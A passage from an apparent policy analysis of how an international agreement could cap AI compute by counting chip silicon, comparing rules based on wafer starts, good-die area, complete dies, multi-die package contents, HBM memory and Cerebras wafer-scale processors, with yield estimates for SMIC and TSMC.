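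Packaging adds further losses. Industry sources told CSIS that about 75% of 910Cs survived packaging, and Wccftech's *China’s Huawei Can Make ~750,000 Advanced AI Chips Despite US Sanctions* repeats that figure. If 40% of dies pass testing and 75% of packages work, 30% of the original dies end up in working chips. That would reconcile the *Financial Times* figure with the banks' figures, but Mizuho attributes its 30% to the foundry, so the match may be a coincidence.

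Solving the Poisson formula for defect density shows what these yields would imply about the process. The middle column below assumes that every good die is flawless, and the last column assumes that Huawei can tolerate any defect in half of the die.

| Yield of a 666 mm² die | Defects per cm² if good dies are flawless | Defects per cm² if half the die tolerates faults |
|---|---|---|
| 20% (Korean report) | 0.24 | 0.48 |
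| 30% (Mizuho; Morgan Stanley for 2025) | 0.18 | 0.36 |
| 40% (*Financial Times*) | 0.14 | 0.28 |
| 70% (Morgan Stanley for 2027) | 0.05 | 0.11 |

*Wafer-scale Computing* (2023) gives a defect density of 0.09 per square centimetre for TSMC's N7 process. At that density, about 55% of 666-square-millimetre dies would be flawless. If Morgan Stanley's 70% yield figure for SMIC in 2027 counted only flawless dies, SMIC would need a lower defect density than TSMC's N7, so the figure more likely includes dies with some cores switched off. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei reportedly acquired two million Ascend 910 AI chips from TSMC* reports that most Ascend chips already ship with some cores disabled. In that case, SMIC's defect density in 2025 may have been three or four times that of TSMC's N7, rather than double.

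Evidence for TSMC's AI dies is also indirect. Epoch AI uses a range of 50–85% for die yield at advanced nodes, with larger dies towards the bottom. It says it estimates such figures from chip specifications and analysts' reports because the companies do not disclose them. The *Financial Times* report treated 60% as the industry standard for chips like the 910C, according to TrendForce. At N7's defect density, only 48% of H100-sized dies would be flawless, so Epoch AI's range makes sense for dies of that size only if it includes salvaged dies.

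No comparable estimate exists for AI dies on SMIC's newer N+3. A 30% yield on N+2 implies 0.18 defects per square centimetre. If N+3 had the same defect density, about 48% of the Ascend 950's 400-square-millimetre dies would be flawless. That is probably too optimistic for a newer process with more patterning steps. TrendForce's coverage of Cambricon described N+2 as the Chinese advanced process with the best yield.

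### From finished chips back to wafers

An inspector or analyst who knows how many chips a company has sold can work backwards to the number of wafers it used. Epoch AI does this for the main American designers:

wafers = units / (dies per wafer × die yield × packaging yield)

For a chip with several logic dies, "dies per wafer" means the number of complete sets per wafer. Morgan Stanley estimates that a wafer holds 78 dies of the 910B, close to the 77 that the formula above gives, so it holds 39 pairs for the 910C. With a die yield of 30% and a packaging yield of 75%, one million 910Cs require:

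1,000,000 / (39 × 0.30 × 0.75) ≈ 114,000 wafers

Epoch AI puts the H100's die yield at 50–85% and its packaging yield at 95–99%. At those yields, one million H100s require between 20,000 and 35,000 wafers.

The formula gives the number of finished wafers. To get wafer starts, an inspector would also have to divide by the line yield, which neither foundry publishes. Epoch AI assumes that a logic wafer is finished about ten weeks before the finished chip ships, and the wafer enters the fab some months before that, so one year's reported sales include chips from wafers started the year before.

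The conversion is most useful as a check on declared wafer starts. If a party declares 50,000 wafers and its customers install a million 910Cs, then its yield is much higher than anyone thought, or it has undeclared wafers or an old stock of dies. But the wide range for the H100 shows how much could go unnoticed. A foundry with a true yield of 85% could claim 50% and hide about two-fifths of its wafers or the dies from them.

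### Wafer starts or good area

A cap on wafer starts is the easiest to check, because inspectors only need to count blank wafers going into production and know which product each one carries. It also counts each party's failed dies against its own cap. The table below compares two parties with the same cap of one million square millimetres, or about 14 wafers if the cap applies to wafer area. One party makes H100s at Epoch AI's range of die yields. The other makes 910C dies, first at a yield of 30% and then at the 70% that Morgan Stanley expects. The totals are in thousands of TFLOPS at 16 bits, before packaging losses.

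| What the cap counts | H100s, 50–85% yield | 910C dies, 30% yield | 910C dies, 70% yield |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wafer area | 420–714 | 124 | 290 |
| All complete dies | 608–1,033 | 169 | 394 |
| Good dies | 1,215 | 563 | 563 |

If the cap covers good dies, the party supplied by TSMC gets 2.2 times as much compute as the other, which is just the difference in compute density. If it covers wafer area, the ratio is between 3.4 and 5.8, and packaging losses would raise it to between 4.3 and 7.6. Weighting the area by process node would not correct for this, because the weights ignore yield.

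A wafer cap also lets a party get more compute from the same number of wafers by raising its yield. If the SMIC party's die yield rose from 30% to 70%, its compute would rise 2.3-fold, without new buildings or extra machines that satellites or customs records might reveal. SemiAnalysis says higher yield would let SMIC raise output without giving Ascend a larger share of its wafers, and that SMIC's best engineers are working on it. In a survey Leachman describes, yield losses fell by an average of 4–6.5% a month, depending on the process generation. At that pace, a loss of 70% would fall to 30% in one to two years. SMIC may well take longer, because the survey covered much older processes and adjusted the results to a small die.

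Yield cannot exceed 100%, so with the same number of wafers, a factory at 30% yield can raise its output of working dies at most 3.3-fold, and one at 85% by less than a fifth. The agreement would be strictest on the weaker manufacturer at the start and loosen as its yield improved, while the stronger one would gain little. A party relying on TSMC might accept that if it expected a short agreement, and one relying on SMIC might if it expected a long one. The parties could instead reduce the wafer allowance as yields rose, but they would then need the test records that the wafer cap was meant to make unnecessary.

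A cap on the total area of working dies comes closer to limiting usable compute. The SMIC party could start as many wafers as it needed. For one million square millimetres of working 910C dies at a 30% yield, it would need about 64 wafers, compared with 24 to 41 for the same area of working H100 dies. A better yield would save it money but would not let it produce more compute under the cap.

The inspected party decides which dies are good. The foundry or its customer writes the test program, sets the pass marks and keeps the test records that serve as evidence. A party near its limit could raise the pass marks for a few months, store the "failed" dies, and test them again later against lower ones. It would not have to lie about the results, because a die that fails as a top-grade chip may work well as a lower-grade one.

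Morgan Stanley expected SMIC to make 7,000 AI wafers a month in 2025, or 84,000 a year. At 78 dies per wafer and a 30% yield, those wafers would contain about 2 million good dies and 4.6 million rejects. The rejects would cover about 3 billion square millimetres, roughly twice the logic area of all the chips Huawei is likely to make in 2026. If one in ten rejects worked well enough to use, the party would have 23% more dies than it declared.

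Inspectors could test a random sample of the rejected dies. If 5% of the rejects actually worked, a sample of 59 would have a 95% chance of including at least one working die. But whether a die counts as working depends on the test, and a meaningful test requires knowledge of the chip's design, which chipmakers guard closely. Running the chipmaker's own test program would only confirm that the die fails that program.

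Good area is also hard to plan. *Uncertainty-Aware End-to-End Co-Design of Neural Network Processors* (Du, Huang and Zardini, 2026) treats the yield of a production run as random and assigns a probability to reaching any target number of working chips. A party close to its cap would face the same uncertainty. It could start too few wafers and fall short of the cap, or start more and then have to destroy the excess good dies or carry them over to the next year.

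### Counting every complete die

An agreement could count all the complete dies on a party's finished wafers toward its limit, whether or not they work. The area counted for each wafer would be the number of complete dies multiplied by the area of one die. An inspector could calculate this from a photograph of the wafer and the measurements of one die, without seeing test results.

Counting dies leaves out scrapped wafers, the rim and the gaps between dies, so unusable silicon does not count against makers of large dies. Complete dies cover 69% of the wafer for an 814-square-millimetre die and 77% for one half that size. Counting dies also works for wafers that carry several customers' designs, because inspectors can count the AI dies and ignore the rest. The agreement should count dies when the wafer leaves the fab, because a party could avoid a count made at cutting by storing whole wafers.

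Under this rule, a party gains nothing by mislabelling its rejects, since they already count against its allowance. The total also sets a firm upper limit, because a party can't have more working silicon than complete dies. The rule has the same drawback as a cap on wafer starts. In the table above, the TSMC party's lead is between 3.6 and 6.1, slightly larger than under a wafer cap because its bigger dies waste more of each wafer. Better yield still raises compute under an unchanged cap, and makers have a strong incentive to sell even their weakest dies, since an extra working die uses none of their allowance.

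The parties could soften this by counting the area of every complete die, then refunding the area of any die that a party destroyed in front of inspectors. The total would then be closer to the area of good dies, but the parties would not have to agree on what "good" means, because every die a party kept would count. The maker could still destroy weak dies and replace them with strong ones, so the refund would restore some of the incentive to keep only the best. If the SMIC party's yield were 30% and both parties destroyed all their rejects this way, the TSMC party's lead would fall from 3.6–6.1 to about 2.2.

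Refunds would create a new way to cheat, by handing over fake rejects. A party might keep the real dies and hand over dies from an older, cheaper process, or incomplete dies from the wafer's edge that it was never charged for. At 84,000 wafers a year, inspectors would have to process about 12,600 rejects a day. Crushing them would be easy, since a year's worth would weigh between five and six tonnes, but inspectors would also have to check a sample under a microscope to confirm that each sampled die came from the declared design and process.

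## Counting area in packages with several dies

Counting every complete die avoids arguments over which ones work, but the parties still have to decide which kinds of die to count. That is easy for Nvidia's H100, which has a single logic die. AMD's MI355X has ten logic dies from two processes, and its memory stacks contain about a hundred more pieces of silicon. Depending on the rule, an inspector could record anywhere from 880 to nearly 18,000 square millimetres for the package.

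### What a package contains

Compute dies hold the matrix units that do most of the arithmetic. Input/output dies handle the links to other chips and, in some designs, the traffic to memory. XPU.pub's *Huawei Ascend 910* (2025) describes Huawei's original chip as one compute die, one input/output die and several HBM stacks. TechInsights thinks Huawei used an older 12nm or 16nm process for the input/output die to save money.

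In AMD's MI350 series, which includes the MI355X, eight compute dies made on TSMC's N3P process sit on top of two larger input/output dies made on N6. The input/output dies also hold a large cache. AMD kept them on N6 because caches and interconnects gain little from a newer process.

The logic dies and the memory usually sit side by side on an interposer, which Epoch AI describes as usually a passive piece of silicon with dense copper wiring and thousands of connections. TSMC's CoWoS-S packaging puts one sheet of silicon under all the logic and memory. Its CoWoS-L packaging uses a mostly organic sheet, with small silicon bridges where neighbouring dies need the densest wiring. AMD chose CoWoS-S for the MI350 series, and Nvidia chose CoWoS-L for Blackwell.

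An HBM stack is a pile of memory dies on a base die, which passes data between them and the logic. The package may also contain dummy dies, which have no circuits. According to Tom's Hardware, the first Ascend 910 has two, which fill gaps and give mechanical support. Other small dies are capacitors that steady the power supply. *ISSCC 2026*, a conference review by Ahmad, Wong and Nishball (2026), describes an accelerator from the South Korean company Rebellions with silicon capacitors beside each memory stack. Photographs do not always show which kind a die is. Chips and Cheese's *CES 2026* (2026) describes eight small dies in AMD's Venice server processor as probably structural silicon or capacitors.

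### Four rules applied to three packages

An agreement could draw the line in at least four places:

- *Compute dies only*: the dies that contain matrix units.
- *Advanced logic*: every logic die made on a 7nm-class or denser process, whatever it does.
- *Active silicon*: every die with working transistors, including older logic and each layer of memory.
- *All silicon*: everything, including interposers, bridges and blank dies.

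Nvidia's B200 has two compute dies of about 800 square millimetres each and eight HBM stacks. Tom's Hardware's *ISSCC 2026* (2026) gives 110 square millimetres for each compute die in AMD's MI355X. AMD has not published the area of the input/output dies. Each one carries four compute dies, so it must cover at least 440 square millimetres, and the reticle limit keeps it below 858. Huawei's best-documented input/output die is in the first Ascend 910, where it measures 168 square millimetres and sits beside a compute die of 456.

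Calculating memory area requires each stack's footprint and number of layers. Epoch AI uses a standard footprint of 11 by 11 millimetres, or 121 square millimetres. AMD fits 288 gigabytes into eight stacks of 12 memory layers, or 3 gigabytes per layer. At that density, the B200's 192 gigabytes would need eight layers per stack. For the table, the Ascend 910's four stacks are also assumed to have eight layers each, since most of the Samsung memory that Huawei later stockpiled had eight. Each of Huawei's dummy dies is assumed to have the same footprint as a memory stack, and each interposer to be just big enough for the dies on it.

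| Silicon counted, mm² | Nvidia B200 | AMD MI355X | Huawei Ascend 910 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute dies only | 1,600 | 880 | 456 |
| Advanced logic | 1,600 | 1,760–2,600 | 456 |
| Active silicon | 10,300 | 14,300–15,200 | 5,000 |
| All silicon | 10,300 plus small bridges | 16,200–17,900 | 6,600 |

The widest counting rule gives a total area more than six times that of the narrowest for Nvidia's B200, 14 times for Huawei's Ascend 910, and 18 to 20 times for AMD's MI355X. The Ascend 910 is the smallest under every rule, but the order of the other two depends on the rule. The MI355X has slightly more than half the B200's area if only compute dies count, and 10% to 62% more area than the B200 if all advanced logic counts.

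The MI355X and the B200 have nearly equal computing rates. At 16 bits, the MI355X does about 2,500 TFLOPS, half its 8-bit rate, and the B200 does 2,250 to 2,500. If only compute dies count, the MI355X reaches 2.9 TFLOPS per square millimetre, more than Nvidia's newer Rubin. If its N6 dies count too, the figure falls to between 1.0 and 1.4, no better than the B200's. A cap of one million square millimetres would allow 1,136 MI355Xs under the first rule and 385 to 568 under the second, but 625 B200s under either.

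The rank of Huawei's newer 910C would also depend on which dies are counted. Its two compute dies total 1,331 square millimetres, which puts it above the MI355X if only compute dies count and below it if all advanced logic counts.

The definition of "advanced" matters most for the first Ascend 910. If the agreement drew its line at 16/14nm, as the US foundry rule does, the counted area would include the input/output die and rise by 37%, to 624 square millimetres. "Applicable die area" in the US performance-density formula would also include that die, because both 12nm and 16nm processes use fins.

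### Why memory needs its own count

A stack with 12 memory layers and a base die contains 13 dies of about 121 square millimetres each, for a total of about 1,573 mm². That is almost as much as both compute dies of a B200 combined. A stack with eight memory layers and a base die contains about 1,089 mm².

Memory therefore makes up most of any unweighted sum of die area, so a cap on that sum would mostly limit memory. If each of the 5.9 million chips that Nvidia is likely to make in 2026 carried eight 12-layer stacks, the memory would total about 74 billion square millimetres, compared with roughly 9.4 billion for the logic.

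It would also give makers a reason to leave memory out. The B300, a Blackwell part, has the same logic area as the B200 and 288 gigabytes of memory, so it contains about 14,200 square millimetres of active silicon. With half the memory, it would contain about 7,900. Nvidia could then make 80% more chips under the same cap, for 80% more total peak compute, although each chip would be worse at jobs that depend on memory.

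Area is a poor measure of how much data a memory stack holds and how fast it delivers that data, which are the things that matter about a stack. The basic HBM4 standard specifies about 2 terabytes a second per stack, while Ahmad and colleagues report that Samsung demonstrated a 12-layer stack that reaches 3.3 terabytes a second. A stack can be faster without containing more silicon.

No fixed weight for converting memory into logic would suit every purpose, because some AI tasks are limited mainly by how fast data arrives and others mainly by how fast the chip does arithmetic. A treaty could avoid the conversion by setting a separate memory allowance in gigabytes, perhaps with a further limit on bandwidth. Epoch AI similarly estimates logic wafers, packaging and HBM separately when it studies the supply chain.

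That allowance should cover every HBM stack, not just those in recognised AI chips. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384* reports that Huawei stockpiled 13 million stacks, enough for 1.6 million 910Cs, before the United States banned their export to China. It also says that banned memory kept reaching China in packages with a cheap 16nm logic die, because US rules still allowed chips with HBM if their computing performance was low enough. An inspector who counted only the logic in those packages would record very little die area and miss the memory.

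### Stacked logic and the footprint problem

Huawei also plans to stack logic dies. Its method, LogicFolding, splits a circuit between two or more dies and joins them by hybrid bonding, which connects tiny copper pads directly instead of through solder. Ahmad and Wagner explain that the bond works like an extra layer of wiring. Parts of a circuit that would be far apart on one die can sit above each other, so signals travel less far and the chip can run faster. Caixin Global's *Huawei's Bid to Rewrite the Rules of Chip Scaling* (2026) notes that the approach resembles SoIC, a stacking technology TSMC introduced in 2018.

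Huawei states the resulting density per square millimetre of footprint, the area the stack covers when seen from above. Ahmad and Wagner convert its plans to the Bohr formula and get 215 million transistors per square millimetre (MTr/mm²) by 2030 and 295 in 2031. They think the last jump implies a third layer of logic, some use of EUV, or a much more aggressive DUV process. Wccftech's *Huawei Adopts LogicFolding Design for Kirin Chipsets, Bringing Various Advantages* (2026) reports Huawei's target for 2031 as more than 400. The two figures describe the same target, since Huawei's density formula gives results about 36% higher than Bohr's, and 295 × 1.36 is about 400.

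Using the same footprint method, Ahmad and Wagner calculate 460 for a 2026 AMD accelerator with N2 compute dies on N3P base dies. This equals the sum of N2's 236 and the 224 that Epoch AI gives for N3P, so neither process has become denser. Adding the two figures is valid only if the upper dies completely cover the lower ones, which AMD's probably do not.

A cap based on footprint would let a maker add logic by stacking dies, without using more of its allowance. If a maker replaces one die of 800 square millimetres with a stack of two such dies, the footprint stays at 800 square millimetres, but the wafer area used doubles to 1,600. Under a footprint cap of one million square millimetres, the maker could produce 1,250 packages of either kind, and the stacked ones could hold twice as many transistors. If every layer counted towards the cap, the maker could produce only 625 stacked packages,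 which would use the same total silicon as 1,250 single-die packages.

Footprint would miss the most valuable part of AMD's MI355X, its compute dies, because they lie entirely above the input/output dies. It would undercount stacked memory by even more. The Tom's Hardware article *Huawei's quad-chiplet rival for Nvidia's Rubin AI GPUs could use packaging tech* estimates at least 4,020 square millimetres of silicon for the rumoured Ascend 910D, including 1,366 for 16 HBM stacks. The memory figure counts only the footprint of each stack. If each stack had eight memory layers and a base die, the memory alone would contain about 12,300 square millimetres of silicon.

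A footprint rule would probably benefit the party not supplied by SMIC first, although the party that is might favour the rule because stacking is its main route to higher density. Epoch AI estimates that the two logic layers of Nvidia's Feynman should together exceed 500 MTr/mm² of footprint in 2028. Huawei's best AI chip that year should have about 137 MTr/mm² on a single layer, and the first Ascend with LogicFolding is not due until 2030. Nvidia's density lead in 2028 would therefore be nearly fourfold by footprint but about twofold per layer.

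Most of the gain from stacking disappears when each layer's area is counted. If the two dies in Huawei's first folded phone processor are the same size, its density of 238 MTr/mm² of footprint averages 119 per layer, or 23% less than the 155 before folding. The 12.7% gain in clock speed reported by Wccftech makes up only part of that loss. If performance scaled only with density and clock speed, a chip like this would deliver about 13% less per square millimetre of silicon than an unstacked one. An AI chip could do better, because Huawei also claims a 41% cut in power, according to TrendForce, and a designer could use some of that saving to run a faster clock.

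Layers are easiest to count before they are bonded. If inspectors count dies on finished wafers, they count each layer separately and don't have to look inside a stack. They would have to do this before any whole wafers are bonded together, because afterwards they might mistake a bonded pair for one wafer. Samsung has shown an experimental memory chip made this way, with a wafer of memory cells bonded to a wafer of control circuits.

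### Moving functions to avoid the count

A rule that counts only compute dies is the easiest to exploit, because designers can move other functions to other dies, as Nvidia has begun to do with Rubin. Microsoft's Maia 200 puts 272 megabytes of memory on its single compute die, which is about as large as the reticle limit allows. At TSMC's 3nm memory density, with the usual overhead for control circuits, that memory takes up roughly 70 square millimetres. Moving it to a die underneath would free about a twelfth of the compute die for arithmetic.

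AMD has recently made a move of this kind for its own reasons. Each MI355X compute die has its own 4-megabyte second-level cache. Chips and Cheese's *AMD's Instinct MI455X* (2026) finds 192 megabytes of second-level cache in the successor's base dies, and the links to other packages in two additional dies. The change helps compute dies share data, but it frees little area on them, since 4 megabytes need only about one square millimetre on N3P. It also shows how quickly the contents of a "compute die" or an "input/output die" can change.

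The area counted for the MI455X depends even more on those labels. From photographs, Chips and Cheese measured about 747 square millimetres for each of the two base dies and 220 for each of the two outer dies. The packaging hides the edges of the compute dies, which the site guesses are 140 to 160 square millimetres each. Eight of them would total about 1,200 square millimetres, and all the logic would total about 3,100. ServeTheHome (2026) reports that the compute dies use N2 and the others use N3P, so all of these dies are advanced silicon.

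A maker could also hide arithmetic circuits in a die labeled as something else. Intel has built a test chip with processor cores on the lower die and neural-network accelerators on the upper one, so a lower die may hold more than cache and wiring. The base die of a memory stack now has room for logic too. Makers used to build HBM base dies on memory processes, but for HBM4, Samsung uses its 4nm-class logic process, SF4, and SK Hynix uses TSMC's 12nm process. Samsung's base die already includes a programmable engine for testing the memory.

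If all advanced logic counts, a maker gains nothing by renaming a die, but it can move functions to a process just outside the limit. For example, a 7nm limit would not cover Huawei's 12nm or 16nm input/output die. Extending the limit to 16/14nm would leave only a small loophole for planar dies, which gives the maker less room than exempting every die without matrix units.

Counting all active silicon toward a cap encourages chipmakers to remove memory or attach it outside the package. Huawei probably chose slower memory for the Ascend 950PR because HBM was scarce, and a cap could lead chipmakers to the same design.

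The all-silicon rule has a different weakness: makers can lower the counted area by replacing a silicon interposer with an organic one and a few bridges. AMD did this when it moved from CoWoS-S in the MI355X to CoWoS-L in the MI455X. The MI355X's interposer covers at least 1,850 square millimetres, more than twice the area of its compute dies. Saving that silicon would let AMD make more chips under the cap without reducing the compute per chip.

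Leaving interposers and bridges out of the area count is reasonable as long as they contain only wiring. TSMC has now shown a bridge with transistors that strengthen the signals passing through it, so the dies above need less circuitry. The depth of the interface on each die falls from 1,043 to 850 micrometres. This saves less than a tenth of a square millimetre for each group of 128 data lanes in the demonstration, but an agreement that exempted every bridge would give designers a reason to move more circuitry into bridges.

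### A rule that is harder to avoid

The best available rule counts the area of every logic die with non-planar transistors, layer by layer, whatever the die does, and weights that area by process. With this weighting, moving a die from N3P to N6 changes the total gradually instead of removing the die from it. Bridges and interposers would be exempt only if they had no transistors. Memory layers would fall under the separate allowance in gigabytes.

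HBM base dies are hard to classify. They mainly move data, but twelve of them on SF4, enough for an MI455X, would add about 1,450 square millimetres of silicon roughly as dense as TSMC's N5. Exempting them would leave a large area of advanced logic where arithmetic circuits could be hidden. Counting them as logic would favour SK Hynix's 12nm base dies over Samsung's, because the older process has a lower weight. This would give chipmakers a reason to choose base dies with less room for extra circuits.

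Weighting area by process would still overstate AMD's chips relative to Nvidia's. With N5 as the reference, the B300's logic counts as 1,600 square millimetres and the MI355X's as about 2,060 to 2,720. Multiplying area by process density gives 220 billion transistors for the B300 and between 284 and 374 billion for the MI355X. Wccftech's *AMD Instinct MI350, MI355X Launched* lists published totals of 208 billion for the B300 and 185 billion for the MI355X. The estimate is close for the B300 but at least 50% too high for the MI355X, probably because so much of the AMD package consists of interconnects and other circuits less dense than standard logic cells.

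If makers could choose to have area counted from the layout file, AMD would have a strong reason to give access to its files. The counted areas of the two packages would then be within about 12% of each other, and their ratio would be close to the ratio of the packages' computing rates.

Inspectors would also have to follow dies from the fab to the packaging plant. Nothing on an N6 die full of cache and links proves that it will end up in an AI chip, so a maker could declare it as part of a server processor. The maker would have to declare the area and process of every die in each type of package, and the number of dies leaving the fab would have to match the number arriving for packaging. Inspectors could then check a sample of finished packages with X-ray tomography, which builds a three-dimensional image without cutting the package open. Ahmad and Wagner used it to work out the size of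 the memory dies stacked in Huawei's phone chip.

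## Wafer-scale processors and the reticle limit

AMD, Nvidia and Huawei join several dies in one package partly because of the reticle limit of 858 square millimetres. The California company Cerebras sells a processor 54 times that size, cut from a single wafer as one piece, which makes it a useful test for any rule that counts dies.

### Why one exposure stops at 858 square millimetres

A lithography machine projects the pattern for one layer from a mask, also called a reticle, onto the wafer, and its optics shrink the image to a quarter of its width and height. A standard mask has room for a pattern of about 104 by 132 millimetres, which shrinks to 26 by 33. The optics also can't form a sharp image over a much wider area. The machine therefore prints one field, moves the wafer and prints the next.

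The reticle limit is the same for SMIC's DUV machines and TSMC's EUV machines, whatever the process node, so a single die seems like a natural unit for an agreement. Nvidia's H100, at 814 square millimetres, already fills 95% of the exposure field, so a cap on the number of dies would seem to cap their total area as well.

High-NA EUV machines will soon lower that ceiling. They collect light from a wider angle to print finer features, and their optics shrink the mask pattern eightfold in one direction and fourfold in the other. This cuts the field to 26 by 16.5 millimetres, or 429 square millimetres, according to The Next Platform. A maker that adopted these machines would need two dies where it now needs one, so a cap on dies would become stricter for a party just as its process improved.

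### One chip from 84 exposures

On an ordinary wafer, narrow strips called scribe lines separate the dies, and the saw cuts along them. Cerebras has TSMC run wires across these strips and leaves the dies joined. *Cerebras — Faster Tokens Please* (Xie, Nanos and Kan, SemiAnalysis, 2026) describes the chip as a grid of 12 by 7 identical exposures, each covering about 550 square millimetres, well within the reticle limit. The exposures must be identical because the wires leaving one must line up with those entering the next.

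Short wires on silicon carry far more data per watt than links between packages. In *Wafer-Scale AI*, a presentation by Cerebras's chief technology officer, Lie (2024) puts the bandwidth between the dies of one wafer at 242 terabytes a second for 97 watts, and estimates that a server with eight H100s uses 588 watts to move 7.2 terabytes a second.

Almost no chips this size would be usable if they had to be free of defects. Cerebras' *100x Defect Tolerance* (2025) cites a density of 0.1 defects per square centimetre for TSMC's 5nm process, or about 46 per chip. By the Poisson formula, fewer than one chip in a billion billion would have none.

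Cerebras therefore limits the silicon lost to each defect by dividing the wafer into 970,000 cores of about 0.05 square millimetres, roughly 1% of the size of an H100's. It enables 900,000 of them. WikiChip Fuse's *A Look at Cerebras Wafer-Scale Engine* describes how a nearby spare replaces a faulty core and redundant links reconnect the grid around it, so software can still use the chip as a regular grid. Cerebras estimates that the 46 defects disable only about 2 square millimetres of silicon, while the same defect density would disable 361 square millimetres on a wafer of H100-sized dies.

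Xie and colleagues report that Cerebras also orders custom masks for the upper wiring layers of each batch of wafers to route around defective areas, which raises costs. They say that nearly every wafer TSMC delivers is good enough to use. But Cerebras writes that even fault-tolerant chips won't yield close to 100% in practice, because a cluster of defects can overwhelm the spares.

### How much the wafer computes

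Cerebras' current wafer-scale processor is the WSE-3 Turbo, announced in August 2026. *The Future of AI is Wafer Scale*, a Cerebras paper, lists an area of 46,225 square millimetres, 4 trillion transistors, 900,000 cores and 250 PFLOPS (250,000 TFLOPS). The Turbo uses the same silicon as the 2024 WSE-3, which according to Lie is made on TSMC's 5nm process and has 44 gigabytes of on-chip memory.

StorageReview's *Cerebras CS-4* notes under its specification table that the 250 PFLOPS is a sparse figure, which counts operations on zeros that the chip skips. Cerebras has published no dense rate for the WSE-3, but Xie and colleagues say that chip's headline figure of 125 PFLOPS assumes an eightfold speedup from skipping zeros. That would make its dense rate 15.6 PFLOPS.

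The core count supports this. Each WSE-3 core does eight 16-bit multiply-add operations per clock cycle, so 15.6 PFLOPS from 900,000 cores implies a clock of 1.09 GHz. That is almost the same as the 1.1 GHz that *Benchmarking the Performance of Large Language Models* (2024) gives for Cerebras's previous, 7nm generation.

The Turbo's dense rate is more likely to be about 31 PFLOPS than the 25 PFLOPS given in The Next Web's *Cerebras launches the CS-4, its first multi-wafer system*. *Cerebras's Next Generation CS-4* (Xie, Shan and Chu, 2026) reports that the Turbo is a WSE-3 at double the clock speed, which would put it at the higher figure. The lower figure is a tenth of the headline rate. That ratio was right for the older WSE-2, which Cerebras advertised at 75 PFLOPS and which Gwennap's *Cerebras Dives Into WSE Architecture* rates at 7.5.

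| | WSE-2 | WSE-3 | WSE-3 Turbo | Nvidia H100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TSMC process | 7nm | 5nm | 5nm | 5nm family |
| Area, mm² | 46,225 | 46,225 | 46,225 | 814 |
| Dense 16-bit PFLOPS | 7.5 | 15.6 | 25–31 | 0.989 |
| TFLOPS per mm² | 0.16 | 0.34 | 0.54–0.68 | 1.21 |

The original WSE-3 has little more than a quarter of the H100's compute density, and the Turbo has about half. Taken at face value, the Turbo's headline figure works out to 5.4 TFLOPS per square millimetre, more than double the figure for Nvidia's Rubin.

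Memory explains much of the shortfall. At six transistors per bit, the WSE-3's 44 gigabytes of SRAM need about 2.1 trillion transistors, more than half of the chip's total. The H100 has 332 multiply-add units per square millimetre and the WSE-3 has 156. Xie and colleagues say that SRAM takes up half of the wafer's area. If so, the other half has 312 units per square millimetre, nearly as many as the H100.

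Half may be too high, though. At the size of TSMC's 5nm memory cell, with the usual overhead for control circuits, 44 gigabytes should need only about a quarter of the wafer. Cerebras splits the memory into small blocks, one per core, which probably raises the overhead. If the true share is nearer a quarter, the design of the cores must account for the rest of the gap. Cerebras chains together many small vector engines, whereas most competitors use large matrix units that do more arithmetic per square millimetre (xpu.pub, 2024).

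The Turbo also shows that a maker can raise compute without adding silicon. The WSE-3 drew about 25 kilowatts, or 0.54 watts per square millimetre, well below the H100's 0.86. Better power delivery and cooling let Cerebras raise the power density. A rack with three Turbos draws 125–135 kilowatts, or up to 0.97 watts per square millimetre of silicon.

### Three rules tested

Suppose first that an agreement caps the number of dies. A Turbo and an H100 would each count as one die, although the Turbo does 25 to 32 times as much dense 16-bit arithmetic. A party could therefore multiply its compute within the cap by filling its quota with wafer-scale chips. The drafters could instead count each exposure as a die, as Lie's presentation does, but makers would then have a reason to enlarge each exposure towards the reticle limit.

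A threshold per die fails in the other direction, because it catches the wafer-scale chip and misses the same silicon in smaller pieces. The US export thresholds show how. The original WSE-3 has a total processing performance of about 250,000, which is 52 times the level that puts a chip in the upper category. If Cerebras sawed the wafer into its 84 exposures, each piece would have a total of about 2,980 and a performance density of 5.4. Both figures belong in the lower category, so all 84 pieces together would face looser rules than the uncut wafer. (The pieces would need extra input/output circuits to work alone.)

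Total area avoids both problems because it stays the same whether or not the maker cuts the wafer. The table compares H100s with Turbos, assuming that every Turbo wafer and 50–85% of H100 dies work.

| Rule | H100s, dense PFLOPS | Turbos, dense PFLOPS | Turbos relative to H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cap of 1,000 good dies | 989 | 25,000–31,250 | 25–32 times |
| Ban on dies above 1,000 TFLOPS | No limit | None allowed | 0 |
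| One million mm² of good dies | 1,215 | 541–676 | 0.4–0.6 times |
| One million mm² of complete dies | 608–1,033 | 541–676 | 0.5–1.1 times |
| One million mm² of wafers | 420–714 | 354–442 | 0.5–1.1 times |

An area limit still puts the Turbo at a disadvantage, by a factor of about two if only good dies count. That gap is no larger than those between ordinary chips on the same node, such as the A100 and Biren's BR100. It narrows under the two area rules that also count failed dies, because the wafer-scale chip wastes so little silicon.

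These errors would matter in practice. The survey *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) reports that OpenAI agreed in January 2026 to take 750 megawatts of Cerebras capacity through 2028, in a deal worth over $10 billion. If Turbos used all of that power, an inspector counting dies would record about 17,000 units, but it would take between 430,000 and 540,000 H100s to match their dense computing rate.

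Peak arithmetic also understates the usefulness of these chips because it leaves out memory bandwidth. The Turbo reads its on-chip memory at 43 petabytes a second. Per square millimetre of logic, that is nearly 70 times Rubin's memory bandwidth, and it lets the Turbo generate answers for a single user much faster than a conventional chip. An allowance for HBM in gigabytes would not cover the Turbo's memory, because the chip has no HBM, but the area cap does because the SRAM is on the logic die.

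This may change with the CS-6, a system Cerebras plans for later in the decade. ServeTheHome's *Cerebras Talks Going Rack-Scale with Their WSEs at Hot Chips 2026* (2026) reports that Cerebras will stack memory on top of the wafer and apparently cut the SRAM to make room for more arithmetic circuits. Compute per square millimetre of logic would rise, and the stacked memory would count under the separate allowance.

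With wafer-scale chips, each wafer start also yields one chip, apart from the few wafers that fail, so a cap on wafer starts is effectively a cap on chips. This makes declarations easier to check. A given number of H100s could have come from a wide range of wafer counts because their yield is uncertain, but a thousand Turbos came from only slightly more than a thousand wafers. Because so few wafers fail, the maker can't hide many chips by understating its yield or produce many more by improving it.

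### Wafer-sized assemblies of separate dies

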